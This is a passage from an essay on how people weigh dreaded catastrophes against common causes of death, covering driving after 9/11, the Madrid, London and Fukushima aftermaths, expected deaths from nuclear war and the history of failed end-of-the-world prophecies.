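Some people who switched to driving may have wanted to save time rather than been afraid to fly. Garrick Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths*, 2005) that after the attacks people were either afraid to fly or "discouraged by the security hassles". An earlier paper he co-wrote linked the new airport checks to lower demand for flights. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an essay citing an estimate that delays and costs at airports lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

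Based on these studies, several hundred or more Americans probably died on the roads because of the attacks. The data can't isolate fear of flying as the cause, although the popular version is that about 1,600 people died because they were too frightened to fly.

### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, looked for the pattern reported in the United States after the September 11 attacks, when people avoided flying, drove more and died in more crashes. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but highway traffic fell slightly and so did fatal crashes.

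Several differences could explain this. Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 inhabitants, against 808 in the United States in 2001, and its public transport was better. Spaniards had also lived through decades of attacks by ETA, the Basque separatist group, so another bombing may have alarmed them less. Two countries are too few to show which difference mattered. The result is consistent with Gigerenzer's account, because fear can cause road deaths only if people have a more dangerous way to travel and switch to it.

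The Spanish data also match the attack poorly. López-Rousseau used figures for long-distance trains and highways, but the bombers attacked commuter trains. Passenger numbers on Madrid's commuter lines did not recover until September, and commuters who switched to driving across the city would hardly have affected national highway statistics. Not everyone avoided public transport. Use of the Madrid metro fell by about a fifth on the day of the bombings, then reached 3.2 million journeys the next day as crowds travelled to a demonstration against the attacks.

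Some people in London switched to cycling after bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people on 7 July 2005. Ayton and colleagues extrapolated from previous years to predict what would have happened without the attacks. From the bombings until the following March, underground journeys were 7.1 per cent below the prediction and cycling on main roads was 10.6 per cent above it. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were hurt or killed than predicted, an increase of 15.4 per cent, while casualties in cars did not rise.

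Most of those 214 people were injured, not killed. The link with fear is again uncertain. The underground was running fully by 4 August, so closures can't explain the lasting fall in journeys. But the charge for driving into central London had gone up from £5 to £8 three days before the bombings, which gave drivers another reason to cycle. Cyclist deaths had also been unusually high in the spring, before the attacks.

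### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people in Japan and disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, where three reactors melted down. The authorities ordered people nearby to leave, and within 14 months Japan had stopped generating nuclear power. Since people dread nuclear power more than almost any other technology, the accident has become a standard example of a response that killed more people than the radiation did.

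| Cause | Estimated deaths | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 130 | Projected cancer deaths over the long term |
| Evacuation | 1,232 | People who left the area |
| Dearer electricity | 1,280 | 21 cities, 2011–14 |
| Less air conditioning | 7,710 a year | Japan, 2011–15 |

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020), economists writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, give the first two figures and say that no death could yet be attributed directly to radiation. Japan's labour ministry had already accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as radiation-related in 2018, but it did so to award compensation, which requires less certainty than a scientific finding. The projection of 130 comes from a 2012 study by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson, who gave a range of 15 to 1,100. They assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at tiny doses. Nobody can confirm this, because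 a hundred extra cancers could not be detected among the millions that occur anyway.

The evacuation figure is also uncertain because local panels decide which deaths to attribute to the disaster when families apply for condolence payments, and their judgements vary. Fukushima prefecture's total has since passed 2,300, but it includes the deaths of some people whom the tsunami displaced.

The projection of 130 deaths is for a population that did evacuate. People who stayed would have received larger doses, so dividing 1,232 by 130 does not show that the evacuation was a mistake. The 1,232 deaths should be compared with the number of people who would have died if nobody had left. Much of the harm came from how the evacuation was done. Koichi Tanigawa and other doctors reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents had died during or soon after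 it, many of them moved without proper medical care. Officials could have sheltered frail patients in place for a few days and still moved healthy families out.

The estimate for electricity comes from Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels, which cost more, so prices rose most where companies had relied heavily on reactors. They rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. The economists used these differences to estimate how much households cut their consumption, and found that cold weather became deadlier where electricity had become more expensive. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths to the price rises between 2011 and 2014.

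The 21 cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. If the evacuation counts as part of the accident, the claim that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident depends on this step, because 1,232 and 130 add up to slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the cities. Scaling up assumes that people in small towns and the countryside respond to prices and cold as city dwellers do. The economists also had no direct data on consumption, so they inferred it from a survey of household spending. The survey left out people living alone, who may be among the most vulnerable to cold. Oil prices also peaked in 2012, so the closures did not cause all of the increase in bills.

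During the power shortage, the government set regional targets for saving electricity and urged people to use less air conditioning. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, particularly on very hot days. Most of the reduction in consumption came from incentives other than price. The news site Context gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year, mostly among elderly people.

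That is nearly seven times the yearly toll that Neidell and colleagues' national figure implies, and it falls in summer, when they found little effect. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Neidell's team tried to isolate the effect of price by removing general changes in energy-saving behaviour. But such a large gap between two careful studies of the same shutdown is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

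If He and Tanaka are right, many of the victims turned off their air conditioners because the government had asked them to, not because they feared radiation. The households in Neidell's study were responding to their electricity bills. Dread may have influenced the earlier decision to keep the reactors closed, but a regulator could also have had good reason to stop similar reactors after a meltdown until engineers had checked whether they would survive a tsunami. A full account of that decision would include the chance of a second accident, which lowers the net harm of closure, and the air pollution from burning more fossil fuel, which raises it.

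### How long the reactions lasted

In the United States, the shortfall in air travel shrank by almost half between October and December 2001, and fatal crashes were back at the five-year average after a year. Gigerenzer says that road traffic had also returned to normal by then, but his figures show only that it stopped growing. Rural interstate traffic was 4 to 5 per cent higher in the winter of 2001–02 than in the previous winter, and it fell by only 0.2 per cent the following winter. If driving stayed high while crashes fell, the extra miles are even less likely to explain most of the deaths, and a temporary cause such as stress becomes more plausible.

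Airport security could still have had a lasting effect on road deaths, even though crashes returned to their usual level. An extra 500 deaths a year would be about 40 a month, too few to stand out when monthly crash totals had varied by more than 100 even in the stable years before 2001.

Travellers mostly resumed their habits within weeks or months, though some may have stayed afraid and flown because they had to. Government decisions lasted longer. Japan restarted only two reactors before August 2015, and those ran for just over a year. The higher electricity prices lasted beyond the period that Neidell and colleagues studied.

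## Whether fearing catastrophe more than common deaths is a mistake

People who agree on every death count can still disagree about whether the public is wrong to fear nuclear war more than heart disease. Some think a government should worry most about whatever kills the most people, while others think it also matters how people die, who put them at risk and whether they consented. Lawyers and psychologists have mostly had this argument over pollution and nuclear power, where counting lives tends to make public fear look excessive. For nuclear war, counting lives can support the public's fear.

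### Regulators who count lives

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads governments to spend money where it saves few lives. His best-known example is a waste dump in New Hampshire that was litigated over for ten years. It was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil, for about $9.3 million, would have raised that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp, and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save more lives.

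Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of probability neglect, took a similar position in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and wanted politically independent experts to weigh costs against benefits. His *Misfearing* (2006) defines the term as either being afraid when there is no significant danger or neglecting a serious risk.

The swamp is an easy case because nobody was exposed, so nobody's consent was at issue. The road deaths after 11 September are a better test. Someone who drove from Boston to Chicago because they thought it safer than flying made a mistake by their own standard, since they wanted to stay alive and chose the more dangerous way to travel. Someone who knew the figures and still preferred to be at the wheel didn't make that mistake. Traffic statistics don't show how many drivers were of each kind.

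### Deaths that people did not agree to

A death toll is not a neutral measure of risk. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer per tonne of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner, so companies and miners could cite accurate figures for opposite conclusions. Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued in "Defining Risk" (1984) that choosing a measure means deciding which consequences matter, which is a political choice even when scientists make it. Paul Slovic has likewise long argued that people who rate a hazard as riskier than its death toll suggests are often considering control, consent, fairness and the chance of a disaster, factors that experts leave out.

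The Fukushima Daiichi power station, for example, supplied electricity to the Tokyo region, while the people who had to leave their homes lived in Fukushima and bought their power from a different company. The towns beside the station had at least accepted it and received subsidies for doing so. Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres away, had no such arrangement, but its residents also had to leave when the wind carried fallout there. The villagers would have a fair complaint even if the radiation never killed anyone.

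But the complaint doesn't show that Japan should have kept its other reactors closed. If He and Tanaka's estimate is even roughly right, the drive to save electricity exposed many elderly people to dangerous heat, and nobody had asked them either. Paying villages like Iitate might have been a better remedy.

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that the fears he calls irrational express people's ideas of a good society. Replacing those fears with expert cost-benefit analysis, they argued, would therefore remove these values from the law along with any factual errors. Sunstein replied that cultural influence on beliefs about risk is one more product of limited human reasoning, since people pick up many of their beliefs from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to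 democracy rules out dismissing public perceptions on those grounds. Kahan later added, in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), that Sunstein could not explain why disputes over guns, climate change or nuclear power set members of the public against one another rather than against experts.

Much of this dispute comes from mixing beliefs about deaths with judgements about how much those deaths matter. Suppose a woman's dislike of the company that owns a reactor leads her to believe it will kill thousands. Her belief is a factual error, and a regulator can respect her values without sharing it. If she accepts the official estimate but objects that the company profits while its neighbours bear the risk, she has made no error for an expert to correct. Kahan and colleagues are right that some objections are of this second kind, but their own theory implies that values also distort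 beliefs about the facts, which is a reason to check those beliefs. They also concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that it keeps a divisive contest between ways of life out of the law.

### How much more could a dreaded death count?

Anyone who counts some deaths more than others has to decide how much more. For terrorism to equal heart disease in the United States in 2025, each terrorism death would have to count about 25,000 times as much as a death from heart disease. If each counted a thousand times as much, which was Starr's ratio between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks, the terrorism total would still be only a twenty-fifth of the heart disease total. Dread and lack of consent can therefore justify some extra concern, but hardly 25,000 times as much per death. A better defence of fearing terrorism is that a future attack could be far worse than anything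 in the 2025 figures.

Some governments give deaths in large accidents more weight in their safety rules. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants long treated an accident that could kill 10 people as tolerable if it would happen no more than once in 100,000 years. For 100 deaths, the limit was once in 10 million years. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but has to be a hundred times rarer, so each death in it counts ten times as much. This may be reasonable for chemical plants, but the same rule would make each death in a war that killed 100 million people count ten million times as much as a death in the ten-person accident.

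The values on Slovic's list can also conflict. Suppose a government must choose between a policy that will certainly kill one particular person and spare another, and one that gives each of them an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under either policy. Most people would call the second fairer, but it has a one in four chance of killing both. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, proved in 1980 that a consistent preference for sharing risk equally implies accepting a greater chance of many deaths at once. Someone who cares about both fairness and avoiding catastrophe therefore has to trade one against the other.

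Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected formulas that give large accidents extra weight for their size alone. They argued in 1984 that an accident's importance depends partly on what it reveals about future danger. A deadly train crash may reveal little about the safety of trains, while a small accident at a new kind of plant may be evidence that engineers don't understand the plant. So people who react strongly to an accident with few deaths may be raising their estimate of the probability of a worse one. That can be rational, and experts can check whether the increase is too large.

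### Expected deaths from nuclear war

None of these weights is needed to make nuclear war a serious competitor to heart disease. Expected deaths, the probability of a war multiplied by the number it would kill, are enough, but both inputs are very uncertain. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer from 110 experts on nuclear policy was 5 per cent. The median from 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, was 1 per cent, and for 401 members of the public it was 10 per cent. If the chance is the same every year, these figures can be converted with

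yearly probability = 1 − (1 − total probability)^(1/years)

Over about 21 years, they come to 0.24, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year.

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 18.5 per cent or more. The median understates the average answer of such a group, which must be at least 6 per cent given the published quartiles. The mean is the right figure for anyone who has no idea which expert to believe.

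The largest projected death tolls from nuclear war come from famine. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues studied in *Nature Food* what would happen if soot from burning cities filled the upper atmosphere and cooled the Earth. In their worst case, the United States and Russia explode 4,400 warheads, killing about 360 million people directly and leaving more than 5 billion others without food by the end of the second year. In the smallest war they considered, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, killing 27 million people directly and leaving about 255 million without food. Xia's team assumed that international trade in food would stop.

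The amount of soot is in dispute. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 weapons and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a lasting winter. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel on the ground. Later work has focused on the harvest. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University estimated in 2025 that world maize production would fall by about 7 per cent after a small regional war and 80 per cent after a global one, but they too took the amount of soot as given.

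The table combines several death tolls with published probabilities. The toll of 800 million is a tenth of the world's population, which was the threshold used in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Williams and colleagues summarise the tournament's results.

| Deaths in the war | Yearly probability (%) | Source of the probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.4 | Rounded up from a forecast for 2022 | 20 million |
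| 5 billion | 0.05 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 2.5 million |
| 800 million | 0.11 | Specialists, 2022 | 880,000 |
| 800 million | 0.05 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 400,000 |
| 100 million | 0.5 | The public, 2024 | 500,000 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 50,000 |
| 10 million | 0.24 | Experts, 2024 | 24,000 |
| 10 million | 0.05 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 5,000 |

The figure in the first row is about equal to the number of deaths from cardiovascular disease worldwide, which WHO put at 19.8 million in 2022. The figure in the last row is slightly less than the number of people killed by terrorists in 2025. So the answer can vary by a factor of 4,000 even if every input is one that some informed person would defend.

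The probability in the top row is probably too high for an ordinary year. It is close to the estimate in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, made after Russia invaded Ukraine. A panel of forecasters on an online prediction platform gave a 0.35 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, which they thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. Also, not every full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. The probability in the second row is an upper limit, because the superforecasters estimated the probability of any war that kills more than 10 million people, and most such wars would be smaller.

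The forecasts also seem rather insensitive to the size of the war. In 2022, superforecasters gave a yearly probability of about 0.05 per cent to a war that kills a tenth of humanity. In 2024, superforecasters gave about the same probability to a war that kills more than 10 million people, a category that includes every war of the first kind. These were different surveys, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but it is hard to believe that both medians are right. Expected deaths depend on how much less likely the larger war is.

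The newest large survey is less useful for this purpose. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 22 per cent of 447 foreign-policy experts and forecasters expect a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expect nuclear use, not an estimate of its probability, and even a single weapon used on a battlefield would count.

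A regulator who judges policies by expected lives saved also needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues asked about a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought that the network would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of it being built from 15 to 25 per cent. Multiplying these by the 5 per cent risk, and assuming the minimum of 10 million deaths, gives 12,500 expected lives saved, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give 1,200 lives, at about $420,000 each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved, so the network passes a test like Sunstein's even on the superforecasters' numbers. The best malaria charities save a life for around $5,000, so the network beats them only if the war would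 kill far more than 10 million people. These results come from multiplying several guesses, and the network would not reduce the risk until it was built.

The same arithmetic applies to AI catastrophe, but extinction would kill everyone, so the dispute is over its probability. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that a Lancet commission on threats to health relied on forecasts from 2022, in which superforecasters gave AI a 0.4 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and AI specialists gave 3 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, with 8 billion people at risk, that is about 400,000 and 3 million expected deaths a year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. That would mean at least 80 million expected deaths a year, more than now occur from all causes.

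### Why a typical year misleads

If a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people has a 0.4 per cent chance of starting each year, about 996 years in every 1,000 will pass without one. Someone who compares death tolls in any of those years will find 20 million deaths from cardiovascular disease and none from nuclear war. Averaged over the long run, both cause 20 million deaths a year, but all the deaths from war occur in a few years.

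The decades without nuclear use since 1945 are weak evidence about how low the yearly risk is, though they are better evidence against a high one. If the yearly chance had been 0.05 per cent, a run of 81 years without nuclear use would have had a 96 per cent chance of occurring. At 0.5 per cent, ten times higher, it would still have had a 67 per cent chance, so the record favours the lower figure by less than three to two. At 5 per cent, the chance would have been under 2 per cent.

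Small yearly chances also add up, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. A chance of one in 1,000 each year becomes nearly 8 per cent over an 80-year life. Few people would call a risk of that size from a medicine negligible.

A constant yearly chance of nuclear war is a simplification, because the danger rises sharply in a few crises. Bunn cites John F. Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, those few weeks carried as much risk as eight decades at 0.4 per cent a year or slightly more. Fear that rises in a crisis and subsides afterwards may therefore follow the real danger better than steady concern would, even if it looks fickle. However, the low-risk years are when governments have time to prepare for the next crisis.

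### Killing many people at once

Measured by expected deaths, 100 deaths in one day are no worse than ten a year for ten years. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) argue in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that the sudden event harms a population more, so fearing it more is reasonable. Victims who die young would have had children, and the sooner they die, the longer the population goes without them and their descendants.

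Bodemer and colleagues illustrate this with 40 people in four equal age groups. At each step, everyone moves up an age group, the oldest die and each young adult has one child. In one version, a disaster kills five young adults at the first step. In another, a disease kills one young adult at each of the first five steps. The table shows how many fewer people there are than in a population that suffers neither. The last column applies the same rules to a disaster at the third step, which they did not consider.

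| Step | Disaster at step 1 | Disease, steps 1 to 5 | Disaster at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 35 | 35 |

The loss from the early disaster is 20 greater than the loss from the disease, the difference Bodemer and colleagues report. The difference disappears when the disaster comes halfway through the disease. In their example, the sudden event is worse because all its deaths come early, not because they come together.

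In their simulations, too, the disaster always struck as the slower deaths began. In the first set, with 160 people, half of an age group died either at once or over ten years. In the second, based on the US population of 2010, a fifth of an age group died. The third ignored age, and 30 per cent of a population of 100 died. The sudden deaths usually took more years of life, especially when the victims were children or young adults. In the population of 160, however, the difference shrank over time and sometimes reversed when the victims were older, even though Bodemer and colleagues write that sudden deaths were worse in all their simulations.

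Nobody knows when a nuclear war would happen, so there is no reason to assume it would come before the heart-disease deaths people compare it with. The study therefore gives little support for giving catastrophes more weight than their expected deaths. A better reason to fear sudden losses is that a society may be unable to recover from them. A country can keep its hospitals and farms running if it loses 1 per cent of its people every year, but it may not if it loses half of them in a week. Most of the deaths in Xia's worst case happen this way, after the bombing has stopped. A complete estimate of expected deaths would already include them, but not the loss of future generations.

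### Catastrophes that nobody remembers

Even if dread of sudden mass death was once useful, it may be badly suited to modern weapons. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, suggest people are most sensitive to risks that could wipe out a group the size of their own social circle. Bodemer and colleagues report that fear peaked at risks that kill around 100 people and did not increase for larger numbers. A person whose fear levels off there would be about as afraid of a plane crash as of a famine that kills billions.

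Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the public is more likely to neglect the worst risks than to exaggerate them. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts these risks with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn to prevent overuse because they see the stocks fall, suffer for it and try new rules. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no such lessons, and the first one may leave nobody able to learn from it. People also neglect these risks because they can't recall an example and become numb to very large numbers. Punishment is also a weak deterrent, since a war that destroys a country would probably destroy the courts that could hold anyone responsible.

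Wiener and Sunstein could both be right, because they are mostly concerned with different risks. Terrorist attacks are rare, but people remember the last one, so they may demand too much protection against another. They have no memory of a nuclear famine, so they may demand too little protection against one. Sunstein has accepted part of this, arguing in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that governments should take catastrophic risks seriously even when they are unlikely, and sometimes pay extra to insure against them.

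Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the 2024 forecasts of nuclear war, however, the public's median was twice the experts' and ten times the superforecasters'. This is only modest evidence against him, partly because these members of the public may be unusually worried. Williams and colleagues had originally recruited them through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in subjects such as world news and geopolitics. Wiener's main claim is also about neglect, which depends on what people are willing to do about a risk, and someone can put the chance of nuclear war at 10 per cent without ever mentioning it to a politician.

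## The historical record of fears that the world would end

Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the chance of it from past cases. People who doubt a warning of catastrophe therefore often point to earlier warnings, nearly all of which they remember as wrong. How strong this evidence is depends on what the earlier forecasters predicted, why they believed it and why it didn't happen.

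### Medieval movements and the year 1000

The historian Norman Cohn wrote the best-known account of medieval movements that expected the end of the world, *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). He called them millenarian because they expected an age of peace and justice on earth after God destroyed the wicked. Cohn thought that these hopes spread mainly among uprooted poor people and that prophets turned these people to violence. The British Academy's *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) records that he also traced the apocalyptic beliefs of the Nazis and Communists back to medieval heresy.

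The book ends with Münster, a German city that radical Anabaptists took over in 1534. Anabaptists were Protestants who rejected infant baptism. Their prophet in Münster, Jan Matthys, announced that God would destroy the rest of the world by Easter. They drove out people who refused rebaptism and held property in common. At Easter, Matthys rode out with a few men against the bishop's army, which was besieging the city, and died. John of Leiden replaced him, introduced polygamy and made himself king. The starving city held out until June 1535, when the bishop's troops broke in and killed many of the defenders.

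Münster's Anabaptist movement lasted more than a year after the date it had predicted for the end of the world, but an army surrounded the town, so believers who had changed their minds could not easily leave. Cohn's view of who the Anabaptists were has also held up poorly, since Karl-Heinz Kirchhoff later used property records to show that they came from most levels of the town's society.

Historians disagree about whether people expected the world to end in the year 1000. Jules Michelet, writing in the 1830s, described mass expectation of the Last Judgement. Landes (2000) writes in *The Fear of an Apocalyptic Year 1000* that from the 1870s other historians dismissed this as a romantic legend. They argued that few people knew what year it was, and that Michelet's school had relied on documents about other dates, such as 1010 and 1033, or on later inventions. One of them, François Plaine,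 pointed out that missionaries were still setting off to convert northern and eastern Europe, which would have been wasted effort if the world had only a few years left.

Most medievalists still side with Plaine, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Terror in AD 1000*. Landes thinks they were wrong to look only for fear, because people who expect God to punish their oppressors are also hopeful. Hope makes people energetic, so in his view busy missionaries are weak evidence against apocalyptic belief. In *On the Dangers of Ignoring Apocalyptic Icebergs*, he also treats the few surviving texts as traces of a much larger spoken discussion. That may be right, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because he would expect to find little written evidence whether or not such beliefs were widespread.

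Part of this dispute is about doom fatigue. Plaine's side argued that by the year 1000, Christians had heard too many false alarms to respond to another. Landes replied that when a predicted date passes, committed believers recalculate and try harder to convince other people.

### What believers do when the date passes

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. When that period ended, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Historians usually put their number at 50,000 or more. Some left their crops in the fields, closed their shops or gave money away. The story that they waited on hilltops in white robes is probably a legend.

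Most Millerites left the movement after the "Great Disappointment". A minority decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The church had about 3,500 members when it was formally organised in 1863 and has more than 20 million today. Even if every founding member had been a Millerite, they would have made up only 7 per cent of 50,000 Millerites. The Adventists are famous because they survived, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens after a failed prophecy.

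*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a failed prophecy by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She said that beings from space had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined her group, posing as believers. In their account, the group had made little effort to recruit before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had been turning reporters away began to contact them. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that believers who are too committed to give up reassure themselves by winning converts.

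*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. It had sent prophecies to magazines, planned a book and told visiting teenagers that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book counts this as part of a period of little recruiting, but treats the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of vigorous recruiting.

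The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from space. The researchers and their helpers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

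The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and 24 later volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the prophecy. Kelly calls this recanting. It could also be a face-saving reinterpretation, which is roughly what dissonance theory predicts. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly had already argued that Festinger's team set a stricter test, under which only belief in the specific prophecy counts.

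Kelly's evidence damages the book more than dissonance theory. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author point out that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory without relying on Martin's group. The laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed, however. In a 2024 replication across many laboratories, people who wrote essays against their own opinions shifted towards what they had written. The theory predicts a larger shift when researchers stress that people have a choice, but the replication did not find one. Harmon-Jones objects that even the people given little choice felt fairly free.

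Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly's account of what happens after a predicted date passes. Pentecostals whose predicted apocalypse did not happen made no new effort to recruit, a Baha'i splinter group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses won fewer converts after predictions failed. Two influential reviews had concluded that such groups usually survive, but Kelly found that of the five survivors listed in one review, two had collapsed immediately, one had lost many members, and one could not be traced. So even among people who have staked their reputations on a prophecy, failure usually weakens belief. This suggests that outsiders will lose interest too, at least when a warning comes with a date.

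### From judgement to extinction

Miller's followers expected to be rewarded when the world ended. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) distinguishes a religious apocalypse like this, which gives history a moral conclusion, from human extinction, which leaves a universe that carries on with nobody in it.

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argues that people could not fully grasp extinction while they believed that nature eventually replaces whatever it loses. Edmond Halley suggested around 1700 that a comet had once wiped out life on Earth, but he assumed that new inhabitants had followed. Moynihan recounts that as late as the 1830s the geologist Charles Lyell thought iguanodons might return if conditions were right. Fossils of vanished species gradually undermined this belief. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague destroys humanity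 while the rest of nature continues. Nuclear weapons later made extinction a concern for governments.

Moynihan (2020), in *X-Risk*, denies that modern worry about extinction is religious prophecy in secular form. *Apocalypse, Constantly*, a review of Dorian Lynskey's history of end-of-the-world stories, stresses that the fears in such stories are much older than science. Both can be right, since people may feel a very old fear when they think about the newer idea of human extinction.

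Halley's Comet caused one of the first scares based on a scientific measurement. Early in 1910 astronomers detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in its tail, which Earth was due to cross in May. The *New York Times* reported that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion thought the gas might kill all life. Other astronomers explained that the tail was far too thin to hurt anyone, which most experts had worked out beforehand with a simple calculation of the gas's density. Some people stopped up their keyholes or bought "comet pills", while others held parties to watch. Earth passed by on 18 and 19 May with no noticeable effect.

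### War, famine and computers

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor dates popular fear of technological doom to the end of the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Governments responded to such fears with the League of Nations and disarmament talks. War came anyway and killed around 7 per cent of Europeans, by Landau-Taylor's estimate. Civilisation survived, so Baldwin was wrong about the scale, but dismissing him as a doomsayer would have been a larger mistake, because he correctly foresaw another great war in which aircraft would destroy cities.

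The historian Spencer Weart showed in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that scientists and novelists were imagining atomic destruction in the early 1900s, decades before anyone could build a bomb. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb frightened the public to win support for international control of atomic energy. Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the campaign backfired, because once relations with the Soviet Union worsened, frightened Americans wanted more bombs.

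Public alarm rose again in the 1950s over fallout from weapons tests, and families discussed building shelters, though few built one. Alarm subsided for many years after the 1963 test ban moved American, British and Soviet tests underground. The peace movement shrank, although the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 30,000 by 1980. Boyer thought alarm had subsided because the treaty made the danger seem smaller, underground tests were easy to forget, and activists had turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Alarm returned around 1980 with a new arms race. No nuclear war followed, but the danger remains, so the forecast of nuclear war has not failed in the way that Miller's did.

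Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, wrongly predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people that decade, far fewer than he had forecast. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than he had thought possible, and birth rates fell. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Fear of overpopulation also helped to justify India's sterilisation campaign of 1976–77, in which officials sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich was only one of many influences on that policy, but it shows that acting on a false alarm can do more harm than ignoring it.

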